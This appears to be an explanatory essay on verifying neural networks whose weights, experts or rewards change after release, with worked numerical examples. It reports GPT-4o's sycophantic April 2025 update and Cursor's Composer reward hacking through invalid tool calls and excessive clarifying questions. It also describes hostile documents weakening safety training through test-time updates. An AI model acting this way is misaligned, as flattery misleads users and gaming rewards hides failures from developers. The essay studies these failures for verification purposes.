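The main experiment used Qwen3-4B-Base, an openly available model with about four billion weights. Feng and colleagues trained two copies further, one with fast weights and one without. Both copies trained on the same data, first about 20 billion tokens in texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then about 15 billion in texts of up to 128,000. They compared the two on RULER, a benchmark of tasks such as finding planted facts in long inputs. The table shows average accuracy (%) by input length (thousands of tokens).

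| Model | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k | 256k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without fast weights | 96.6 | 94.1 | 92.1 | 88.7 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 41.7 |
| With fast weights | 96.1 | 95.6 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 43.9 |

The advantage holds from 8,000 tokens upwards but does not widen steadily, although Feng and colleagues describe it as consistent and widening as the input grows. It is 0.6 points at 32,000 tokens, 4.4 at 64,000 and 2.2 at both longer lengths. At 4,000 tokens, the plain model is slightly ahead. The table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of this is chance.

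Two larger models gave similar results. At 64,000 tokens, fast weights raised accuracy from 81.6 to 83.7 percent for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 67.9 to 70.6 percent for Qwen3-14B. On shorter inputs, the gains were between 0.4 and 0.9 points. YaRN, an existing method that rescales how a model encodes token positions, raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 67.9 to 81.3 percent without fast weights. Combining YaRN with fast weights raised accuracy to 82.5 percent.

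The largest gains came in four-billion-weight models that Feng and colleagues trained from scratch on 120 billion tokens, in texts of up to 8,000 tokens. With ordinary attention, the RULER score at 16,000 tokens rose from 6.58 to 19.99. With sliding-window attention, in which each token draws only on a limited span of recent text, the score at 8,000 tokens rose from 9.91 to 26.80. Fast weights seem to help most with text that attention can't reach, which makes sense because they serve as a memory. But these models were weak, and a score of 20 percent is still poor.

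On general-knowledge and common-sense questions, scores rose in eight of ten comparisons and fell in two, but no score changed by as much as one point. In smaller models with 500 million and 1.5 billion weights, the method predicted text better than four alternatives, including an earlier form of test-time training.

Feng and colleagues call the method a "drop-in" enhancement. This is accurate at the start, because they set the new components so that the first updates are zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Further training then changes the model's behavior. A developer who adds fast weights this way therefore has a new released version to test, even before the fast weights change.

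### If the fast weights are reset

Test-time training arguably creates no new verification problem if the program resets the fast weights after every request. Each request then starts from the same weights and uses the same learning rule, so the same input produces the same output, apart from the random word choice that many chatbots use. The whole system is a fixed function of its input, and the changing weights are intermediate results inside that function, like the sums inside any other network.

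Ordinary language models already have something similar, because their attention layers store numbers for every token they have read and use them to process later tokens. *Perspectives on continual learning* quotes the economist Samuel Hammond, who says this store makes a model behave as if its weights had been updated, although they are fixed. If nobody objects to this store, there seems to be little reason to object to test-time training just because some of the numbers it changes are called "weights".

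The argument is correct, so a test of the complete system, updates included, remains valid for later requests. The developer must count the learning rate, chunk size and cap as part of the released version, because changing any of them changes the function. A proof that treats the down-projections as constants covers only the first chunk.

But the argument also applies to systems that never reset. A network that has been learning for a year is a fixed function of everything it has read in that year, as in the earlier point about determinism in adaptive flight software. Verification depends on how much input the function takes and whether the tester can choose it. With a reset, the input is one request, which is manageable, though larger than it looks.

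A test with a short question may not involve test-time training. If the question and answer together fit into the first chunk of 1,024 tokens, the model processes them with its trained weights, because the first update comes only after that chunk. A developer could run thousands of short safety questions, find no difference from a frozen model and still not learn how updates to the fast weights affect the model's answers.

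The tester therefore needs to ask the same question after the model has read texts of different lengths and kinds, including texts written to make it misbehave. An attacker may not need to be the user, because documents that the system retrieves from the web also change the weights.

These long tests should check safety behaviour in particular, because *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that test-time training can weaken the safety training a model received before release. Resetting the weights after a harmful request does not help with that request, since the model has already answered it with the changed weights. Feng and colleagues tested long-text recall, text prediction and general knowledge, but not whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

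The cap on updates could make proofs about the model easier, because it limits in advance how far the fast weights can move while the model reads a document of a given length. A proof that held for every setting of the fast weights within that distance would cover every document of that length. Feng and colleagues chose the cap for numerical stability, however, and do not attempt such a proof.

The reset is simpler to check. After each request, a program can compare each fast weight with a stored copy. The tester can also switch off random word choice, run a request alone, run it again after an unrelated one, and check that the answers match. Repeating this test while one machine serves many users at once can catch programming errors that apply one user's updates to another's request.

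### If the fast weights persist

Chen and colleagues rank the changes a deployed system makes by how long they last. Revisions to an answer disappear with the task, test-time updates last for a session, and changes to the surrounding software and stored skills can accumulate indefinitely. But the mathematics of fast weights doesn't require resetting them after each session, so a developer who wanted the on-the-job learning that Patel describes could leave out the reset.

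The answer to a question would then depend on what the system had read before, and in what order. In the earlier example of a one-weight memory with squared error, W starts at 0 and the rate is 0.5. Suppose one document pairs the key 1 with the value 2, and another pairs the same key with 0. If the system reads them in that order, W goes to 1 and then to 0.5. In the opposite order, W stays at 0 and then goes to 1. With a hundred possible documents and ten readings, there are 10²⁰ possible histories, so no developer can test them all.

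One approach is to pause learning at intervals and test a saved copy of the weights. As with the F-15's stability margins, the results apply only to that copy and start to go out of date once learning resumes. The developer can avoid this by releasing only saved copies that pass, but then the system no longer learns between releases.

The tests would also have to cover more. Learning a new skill can cause catastrophic forgetting, so the developer has to repeat the original tests as well as test the new skill. A system that keeps its weight changes can also carry one customer's private information into another customer's answers. Giving each customer separate fast weights prevents this, but then there are as many versions to test as customers. Transformer warns that hostile users could teach racism to a model that updated on every piece of feedback. A useful test would therefore have testers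 deliberately try to steer the system with many individually harmless inputs, then measure the resulting weights.

The developer can easily restore the original down-projections, but this erases everything useful the system has learned since. To remove only the bad changes, the developer would need a record of which inputs caused which updates.

The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) points out that many techniques for evaluating and aligning models assume a single, static base model, so they are a poor fit for models whose weights change as they read. Hammond suggests a compromise in which the system keeps what it learns during a session in temporary storage, then converts it into a small change to the weights. The developer would use a set of probes to check that the updated model still matches the old one. The check would still depend on the choice of probes,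 and a set of short questions could again miss a change that appears only after a long document.

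## Adding and removing parts of a released network: FlexOlmo

Test-time training changes the numbers inside a network but not its layout. Developers can also change the layout after release, by adding a part, removing one or combining several networks. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) designed the language model FlexOlmo for such changes. Different organisations can supply its optional parts, and whoever runs the model can leave any of them out.

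FlexOlmo is designed to use data that the owners cannot share. For example, a hospital may hold records that would improve a medical model but that privacy law forbids it to hand over. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) propose that each owner train a module on its own computers and contribute only the module. Ai2 promises owners in *Introducing FlexOlmo* that they can deactivate their data at any time.

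### How the experts fit together

A mixture of experts replaces the single MLP in each layer of a language model with several MLPs, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Developers usually do this to reduce computation, since most of the experts are idle for any given token. In FlexOlmo, this design also allows experts to be added or removed after release.

Shi and colleagues first trained a public model with seven billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. A data owner then

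1. takes a copy of the public model and adds a second expert to every layer, identical at first to the public one;
2. trains the second expert on its own data, while the public expert and the attention layers stay fixed;
3. trains one row of router weights for the new expert, starting from a numerical summary of its documents.

Shi and colleagues build the combined model by putting all the experts side by side and stacking their router rows. No owner has seen another's data, but the experts fit together fairly well because each has learned to work alongside the same public expert. In a trial with four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 38.8 for a version without this coordination.

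The router multiplies each row by the list of numbers that represents the token, which gives every expert a score. It keeps the highest scores and turns them into shares that add up to 1. Take a simplified layer that uses two experts per token, and a token for which the news expert scores 3, the public expert 2 and the maths expert 1. The news expert gets a share of e³/(e³ + e²) = 0.73 and the public expert 0.27, so the layer's output is

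0.73 × (news output) + 0.27 × (public output)

Removing the news expert means deleting its row. The two highest scores now belong to the public and maths experts, with shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The maths expert, which had no effect on this token before, now supplies over a quarter of the output. Removing an expert therefore also adds another expert's output in its place.

### What the experts add

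The full model has 37 billion weights and eight experts, four of which it uses for each token. Most of the seven private datasets were stand-ins for private data. The news articles, for example, came from a public web crawl. The table shows some of the scores, and its second row gives the best score of any single private expert in each column.

| Model | Multiple choice | Question answering | Maths | News writing | Code | Average of all tests |
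|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 68.7 | 58.8 | 8.2 | 76.0 | 1.1 | 42.4 |
| Best single private expert | 64.7 | 52.1 | 53.1 | 77.7 | 21.0 | 41.8 |
| All experts, router as stacked | 69.2 | 53.2 | 52.1 | 78.2 | 18.6 | 51.3 |
| All experts, router tuned | 70.8 | 59.8 | 48.5 | 80.7 | 17.2 | 52.4 |

Shi and colleagues report an average relative gain of 41 percent over the public model, but the averages in the table rise by only 24 percent. The gain is large by either figure, and most of it comes from maths and code, which the public model could hardly do.

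The question-answering column matters more for verification. The public model scored 58.8. Adding seven experts and simply stacking the router rows lowered the score to 53.2, even though the public expert's weights had not changed. Anyone relying on the earlier test would have overestimated the expanded model's score by more than five points. Tuning the router on public text reversed the drop.

### What removal guarantees

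Removing an expert requires no training. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at news writing, as they expected, and its performance on unrelated tasks was largely unaffected.

If only the expert and its router row ever depended on the owner's documents, deleting both removes everything the model learned from those documents. Tuning the router weakens this guarantee. Each owner picks public documents that resemble its private ones, using a classifier trained on both. The choice of documents therefore depends on the private data, and tuning on them adjusts every expert's row. After the developer removes the news expert, the other rows still depend slightly on the news data. To remove this dependence, the developer could go back to the untuned rows, which would make the model somewhat worse at question answering, or repeat the tuning without the news owner's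 selection.

Deleting an expert does not remove it from copies of the full model that people have already downloaded. The documents used to train the expert may also appear in the model's other training data, such as the public text.

While the expert is installed, some of the data it was trained on may leak. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents and counted how many documents the models could complete almost word for word within ten attempts. The rate was 0.1 percent for the public model, which had never seen the documents, 1.6 percent for a model trained on them, and 0.7 percent (about 70 documents) for FlexOlmo with the maths expert. That much leakage may be acceptable for maths pages but not for medical records. For sensitive data, they recommend training with differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much can leak.

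Removing data may also leave the related ability in place. The public model scored 76.0 on news writing without any news expert. A developer who wants to remove dangerous knowledge has to keep it out of the shared weights from the start. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to do this by adding removable modules during the original training and directing into them what the model learns from dual-use data (data with both helpful and harmful uses). Anthropic, which took part in the work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models.

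Exact removal becomes harder when owners need to change more than their own expert. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar design to the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. Keeping all the shared layers fixed did not work. A tool-use expert trained that way scored 20.3, compared with 46.4 when training could also change the layers that read and produce tokens. Morrison and colleagues therefore let some shared layers change and averaged the versions afterwards.

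Deleting an expert from this model does not remove its contribution to the averaged shared weights. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) points out that a plain average can be reversed. If three experts have the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 for some shared weight, the average is 0.5. Taking out the third gives (3 × 0.5 − 0.9)/2 = 0.3, which is the average of the other two. This works only if the developer kept the removed expert's weights and has not trained the model since the merge.

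Morrison and colleagues also measured the model after each addition. The safety score, which reflects whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones, rose from 74.9 to 94.0 when they added the safety expert. Maths and code scores hardly changed. The chat score fell from 48.9 in the initial model to 38.7 with all the experts, although they conclude that adding experts does not degrade existing abilities. Retraining the whole model on the new data also lowered the chat score, to about 44, so the modular design is probably responsible for only part of the loss.

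### Growing a layer without changing the output

A developer who wants a larger network without paying to train one from scratch can use Net2Net, an established method that copies existing units and divides their outgoing weights among the copies.

Suppose a hidden unit has an activity of h and an outgoing weight of 0.6, so it contributes 0.6h to the output. The developer copies the unit, including its incoming weights, and gives each of the two units an outgoing weight of 0.3. Together they contribute 0.3h + 0.3h = 0.6h, so the output is the same for every input. Any two outgoing weights that add up to 0.6 would give the same result, and *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) proves the general case.

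Suppose both networks take one training step on an example with h = 1 and a target of 1, using a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. Both output 0.6, so the error is −0.4, and the slope of the loss for each outgoing weight is the error times h, also −0.4. In the original network, the weight goes from 0.6 to 0.64, which raises the output by 0.04. In the grown network, both copies go from 0.3 to 0.34, which raises the output by 0.08, to 0.68.

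The incoming weights behave in the opposite way because their slope is proportional to the outgoing weight, which is now half as large. A small step on them alone therefore changes the output about half as much as before. The developer could cancel both effects by halving the learning rate for the outgoing weights and doubling it for the incoming ones, but the grown network would then learn exactly as the old one did, so the extra unit would be useless.

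A test of current outputs cannot detect any of this, and a limit on the weights can also fail. If h never exceeds 1, capping the original outgoing weight at 1 keeps the unit's contribution at or below 1, but applying the same cap to each of the two copies allows a combined contribution of up to 2.

Another drawback of equal copies is that they receive identical updates, so they stay identical however long training continues. *SPARKLING* (2026) calls this a "symmetry lock" and reports that networks grown by copying recovered more slowly after the expansion, and ended with a higher loss, than networks grown in other ways. *LEMON* (2023) breaks the symmetry by splitting the weight unequally, say into 0.2 and 0.4. This still leaves the output unchanged, but the incoming weights of the two copies now get different updates, so the copies diverge. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language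 Models?* (2026) instead adds a little noise to the copies, so the new network matches the old one only approximately.

A developer can also grow a network without changing its output by adding units whose contributions cancel, as *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) describes, or by adding a connection with a weight of zero, as in Erden and Faltings (2024), *Directed Structural Adaptation to Overcome Statistical Conflicts and Enable Continual Learning*. Adding a whole layer is less reliable because the new layer has to pass its input through unchanged. This works for ReLU units, which output zero for negative sums and the sum itself otherwise. It fails for units with an S-shaped curve, as *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) notes, because applying the curve twice gives a different result from applying it once.

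### Merging by averaging weights

The simplest way to merge two networks is to average each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other. This works best when both networks started from the same weights and have changed only a little since.

Averaging the weights of two networks can break a property that both satisfy, even when each has only one ReLU unit. In network A, the incoming weight is 2 and the outgoing weight is 0.5. In network B, they are 0.5 and 2. For any x between 0 and 1, both networks output exactly x, so both satisfy the property from the first section that the output never exceeds 1. The averaged network has weights of 1.25 and 1.25, so it outputs 1.5625x, which exceeds 1 for every x above 0.64.

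Morrison and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on a large scale. They trained separate models for each subject, starting with a long stage on specialised text, and averaged the weights. The merged model scored 6.5 overall, compared with 31.3 for the model they started from, and the safety score fell from 51.3 to 9.1. When they skipped the long stage, the models stayed closer together and the merged model scored 36.9, better than the original. Testing the separate models would not have shown which merger would work.

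### Pruning and reduced precision

Developers also shrink released models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning deletes weights, units or experts that seem to matter little. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits.

Small rounding errors can add up when they are all in the same direction. If six connections carry the same input x, each with a weight of 0.16, the output is 0.96x. Rounding to one decimal place raises each weight by 0.04 to 0.2, so the output becomes 1.2x, which is over the limit of 1.

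Pruning whole experts from a standard mixture of experts works badly because the experts tend to specialise in surface features, such as prepositions and punctuation, so almost every task needs most of them. *EMO* (2026) describes a model that avoids this by making all the tokens in a document share a pool of experts during training. According to The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent*, EMO lost only about one percentage point on average over several benchmarks when researchers kept 32 of its 128 experts, though the loss on a single task could be larger.

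Using fewer experts per token deletes nothing from the network, but it can cause a large loss that some tests miss. When Morrison and colleagues cut the number of active experts from four to three, the safety score fell from 94.5 to 93.3, while the maths score fell from 55.1 to 19.5. A developer who made this change to save money and reran only the safety tests would have missed the drop in maths.

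### Carrying old results over to the new structure

The proof methods from the first section describe each unit of the network in a formula. Adding or deleting a unit changes the formula, so the old proof does not cover the new network. This is especially difficult for networks that add units as they run, like the Dynamic Cell Structure on NASA's F-15.

The developer can redo the proof from scratch, or prove that the new network's output stays close to the old one's. If the old output never exceeded 0.9 and the two outputs never differ by more than 0.05, the new output can't exceed 0.95. For a copied unit, the algebra above already proves that the difference is zero, apart from rounding error, but this result holds only until the next training step.

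Pruned networks take more work to verify, especially if the developer retrains them afterwards. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) analyses the difference between two networks directly, and finds that this makes some kinds of equivalence efficient to prove but not others. It also proposes a form of equivalence, based on the network's confidence in its answer, that covers large parts of the input space and not just small regions around chosen inputs.

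Parts of the old proof may also be reusable. A proof for a ReLU network typically rules out combinations of on and off units that would violate the property. *MUC-G4* (2025) checks whether those arguments still apply to the smaller network. Most still applied after quantization, which suggests that rounding rarely switched units on or off. Pruning changed the on/off pattern more and made the new proof take more computation.

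A new network that is proven equivalent to the old one has the old one's faults as well as its strengths. Equivalence is also much harder to prove for a language model with billions of weights, so developers of models like FlexOlmo have to rely mainly on tests.

### Testing the modules and their combinations

A developer can verify some things about FlexOlmo by testing it module by module. The public expert and the attention layers never change, so removing all the private experts restores the original public model exactly. Comparing the files is enough to confirm this, and the original model's test results then apply again. The developer can also test each private expert together with the public one, the same pairing used to train it.

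Records of which experts handled each token could save some retesting. In the simplified layer above, an expert that handled no token in a test could not have affected the answer, so the developer could skip that test after removing the expert. But FlexOlmo uses half its experts for every token in each of 32 layers, so the developer could probably skip few tests. In EMO's formula, the router calculates shares over all the experts it can choose from before selecting any, so deleting even an unused expert changes the shares of the others.

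Mixed inputs are harder to test. The news row was trained against the public row on news, and the maths row against the public row on maths, but training never compared news with maths. An article about election statistics requires that comparison. Shi and colleagues lower every private expert's score by a learned amount to make the competition fairer, which raised the four-expert average from 45.8 to 46.7. There are 70 ways to choose four experts out of eight, and the choice is made in each of 32 layers, so a single token has about 10⁵⁹ possible routes. Erden and Faltings avoid mixtures by building a separate network for each new kind of data and choosing one network for each input, but a wrong choice sends the whole input to the wrong network.

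Experts that are each safe alone can be unsafe when mixed. Suppose the network's output must stay below 0.1. On some input, expert A outputs 0 and expert B outputs 1, and the next layer takes a value h and outputs h if h is at most 0.5 and 1 − h otherwise. With either expert alone, the final output is 0. If the router weights each expert by one half, the next layer receives 0.5 and outputs 0.5, which is over the limit. Testing each expert alone would miss this violation.

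The multiple-choice scores in the table show a harmless example of this. On its own, every private expert did worse than the public model, but the combination did better than all of them. If useful abilities can appear only when experts are combined, harmful ones presumably can too.

Ten optional modules, each present or absent, allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. FlexOlmo's seven private experts allow 128. If each of the ten modules also has an old and a new version, the number rises to 3¹⁰ = 59,049. A developer could test the bare model, each module alone, every pair and the full set in 57 rounds, but would miss any fault that appears only when exactly three modules are present. Offering customers a short list of configurations, testing each as a released version, and making the software load only those is probably more practical.

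## Changing the reward or the instructions: GPT-4o, Cursor and Grok

Developers can also change how a released model behaves without changing its layout. They can change the reward, which has no effect until the next round of training, or rewrite the standing instructions (the system prompt), which takes effect at once.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its most widely used model. The updated model was sycophantic, a term Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* applies to models that single-mindedly pursue human approval. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A longer account published three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), admits that besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.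 The commentator Sean Goedecke writes that it would even agree with users who believed they could fly. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the first account thin but compared the second to a good post-mortem of a system outage.

OpenAI trains such updates in two stages. It first fine-tunes the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and the learning rule makes highly rated answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct, and another whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. Each signal has a weight, which here means its share of the total reward, not a number inside the network.

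The April update added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither post reports an experiment that separates the causes. The explanation is plausible, though, because people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

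### A reward with two signals

A made-up reward with only two signals shows how this can happen:

reward = main score + w × approval score

Here w is the weight on user approval. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval (w) | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer |
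|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The two rewards are equal when 0.8 + 0.3w = 0.6 + 0.9w, so w = 1/3. Above that, training favors the flattering answer because it gets the higher reward. Since the main signal has a weight of 1, this happens when approval makes up more than a quarter of the total weight.

Going from 0.3 to 0.4 changes neither reward by more than 0.09, but it reverses the direction of training. Each further round then makes flattery a little more likely, so a small difference in reward can grow into a strong tendency to flatter.

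Two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Say w starts at 0.2 and the main signal has a weight of 1. If one team raises w to 0.3, the candid answer still scores higher. If another team instead cuts the main signal's weight to 0.8, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.66. With both changes, the flattering answer scores higher, with 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.75 against 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.73 for the candid one. Testing each change alone would miss this problem, just as testing FlexOlmo's experts one at a time can miss a fault in the mixture.

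### Why the checks passed

OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their responses with those of other users. Those given the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, said this one "felt" slightly off, but their concern was more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

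OpenAI released the update because of the user trial, and has since called this the wrong decision, though that is easier to see in hindsight. Testers' unease is weaker evidence if they often felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and OpenAI does not say how often they did. But the user trial was also weaker evidence than it looked, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please users should get good ratings from them. In the example above, the fault that the trial should have caught triples the approval score, from 0.3 to 0.9.

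The offline tests passed for a different reason. Developers tend to write tests for failures they have seen or expect. If a reward reliably prevents a failure, they may never think to test for it, so when the reward changes, the failure can occur without any test detecting it. The old tests still measure skills such as maths and coding, which the new reward protects as well as the old one did. Both answers about the business plan might add up the costs correctly, so an arithmetic test would give them the same mark. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for harm by malicious users.

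One partial remedy is to score the new model's answers with the old reward. If w was 0.2 before the update, a switch from candid to flattering answers lowers the old reward from 0.86 to 0.78. The developer can see this drop without a test for flattery. Someone should read the answers whose scores fell, although a drop doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because the developer changed the reward in order to change the answers.

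The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so OpenAI had stated the right property but failed to verify it before release. There was also a validation problem. OpenAI writes that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. Too much agreement can do far more harm when someone asks whether to stop taking a medicine than when they ask where to go on holiday.

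### The rollback and the promises

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. For a short time, many users were talking to a combination of new weights and emergency instructions that was only a few hours old.

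OpenAI says it restored the previous version but does not identify it. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names a version from November 2024. An outsider who wanted to reuse old test results would need to know which version was restored, because OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since its launch in May 2024.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial looks good. It said it would release some updates first to volunteers who give direct feedback, announce even subtle updates, and list their known limitations.

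These promises are voluntary, and the post sets no score at which a release must stop. The rule about testers' judgement is probably the most important, because it would have applied in April. A sycophancy test will catch the same fault next time, but the next change of reward may remove some other protection that nobody has thought to test. OpenAI also planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily when using feedback. That may be a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but it would be another change of reward and would need the same checks.

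### Cursor's models, retrained from live use

OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came months apart, but Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has released new versions of its own models several times a day. It trains them on what users do with the output. The figures below for speed and improvement come from Cursor.

The first model trained this way was Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

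0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only when p is above 25 percent. With rewards of 0.6 and −0.4, the threshold would be 40 percent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion.

The training method, called a policy gradient, changes each weight in proportion to the reward multiplied by a slope. The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises as that weight rises. For example, suppose a model has one weight, θ, and shows a suggestion with probability q = 1/(1 + e^−θ). The slope for showing a suggestion is then 1 − q. If θ starts at 0, q is 0.5. With a learning rate of 1, an acceptance raises θ by 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and q to 0.59, while a rejection lowers θ by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and q to 0.47. One acceptance therefore balances three rejections, which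 matches the 25 percent threshold.

This calculation needs data from the current model. After an update, the recorded suggestions come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one to get data for the next step. Jain says releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Release is therefore part of training, and a week of testing before each one would remove most of the benefit of this method.

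Cursor could have used a separate filter, which would have been easier to test. Jain cites the finding that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small separate model to score each moment on 11 features and skipped the suggestion if the score was below 15 percent. Such a constraint can hide a suggestion but cannot produce a new one, so tests of what the main model writes remain valid. Cursor accepted that the weights would change because it wanted to use what Tab had already learned about code.

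The resulting Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, with an acceptance rate 28 percent higher. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same number of requests, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. This seems to be a real improvement, but Cursor trained the model to produce this kind of result, and Jain reports no separate measure of the accepted code's quality.

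### Composer and the gaps in its reward

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours. Cursor

1. collects billions of tokens from conversations with the current version;
2. turns the users' responses into rewards and updates the weights;
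3. runs the new version through a set of tests, including CursorBench, the company's own benchmark of programming tasks;
4. releases it if the tests find no significant decline.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits were 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent, and the model responded 10.3 percent faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error margins. Edit survival is a better signal than a thumbs-up, because a programmer who keeps bad code has to deal with the consequences. But users usually respond within an hour, and a security hole may go unnoticed for months, so the reward can't reflect harm that appears that late.

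Composer also learned to exploit gaps in its reward, a problem known as reward hacking. It uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Because these examples were discarded, they were neither rewarded nor penalized. Proper attempts at hard tasks often earned a negative reward, which made them less likely and so raised the probability of an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

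In another case, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Tab's reward creates the same incentive, since making no suggestion earns zero, which is better than the expected reward for a suggestion that will probably fail. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back in those cases, and it also wants Composer to ask about unclear requests. But nothing in Composer's reward limited how often it asked, and the rate of editing would have fallen sharply. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

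Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide, because people with work to do will complain, while a simulated test just records a higher score. This is a fair point about faults that annoy users, but live training did not automatically expose the broken tool calls, because Cursor was discarding that evidence. It works even less well for exposing sycophancy, since the people affected may be pleased. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, but in both of their examples the reward did not capture what users wanted.

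Cursor's frequent releases would make a rollback more complicated. The GPT-4o rollback began four days after the release began. At one version every five hours, Cursor could release 19 versions in that time, each trained on conversations with the one before. If the first was faulty, Cursor would have to find the last good version and discard everything the model had learned since.

According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model from Moonshot. Moonshot's tests are of little use for checking the version of Composer a user has on a given day, because Moonshot ran them on Kimi K2.5.

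### How many answers a test needs

Five hours is enough to run a benchmark, but measuring a rare failure takes many answers. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 answers, and the developer wants to know whether an update has doubled that rate. If it has, n answers from each version should contain about n/10,000 failures from the old version and twice as many from the new one. Both counts vary by chance, and the standard deviation of their difference (its typical random variation) is about √(3n/10,000).

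A common standard is 5 percent significance and 80 percent power. The first means that the test raises a false alarm for 1 in 20 versions that have not changed, and the second that it detects a real doubling 4 times in 5. To meet both, the expected difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard deviations:

n/10,000 = 2.80 × √(3n/10,000)

n = 10,000 × 3 × 2.80² ≈ 235,000

The developer therefore needs about 235,000 answers from each version, and can expect to find about 24 failures before the update and 47 after. With a new version every five hours, it needs more than 1.1 million answers a day. A person spending a minute on each answer would need about two years of full-time work to check a single version.

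An automatic grader is faster but makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 1 good answer in 1,000, it produces about 235 false flags per version, ten times the increase that the developer is looking for. Relying on the raw flags would then require about 1.8 million answers per version. Having people recheck the flags takes less work, since there should be fewer than 300 per version, but it doesn't catch failures that the grader misses.

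Live use supplies answers much faster. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so 235,000 arrive in less than a minute. But the users are the test subjects, and their responses show only the failures they notice.

Frequent updates also produce more false alarms and make slow decline harder to see. With almost five versions a day, a 5 percent false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about every four days for each property tested, or about five a day for 20 properties. If the failure rate doubles from 1 to 2 per 10,000 in ten equal steps, which could take as little as 50 hours, the first step raises it only to 1.1 per 10,000, and detecting that change would take over 16 million answers from each version. The developer should therefore compare every new version with a fixed older one as well as with the one just before it.

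A developer needs far fewer answers if it knows which failure to test for. On prompts chosen to provoke that failure, the rate might rise from 1 to 2 per 100, and about 2,300 answers per version would be enough to detect the increase. Targeted tests are therefore practical even on a five-hour cycle. But someone has to think of the failure first, and nobody had written a test for the one that occurred in GPT-4o.

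### Grok: new instructions, same model

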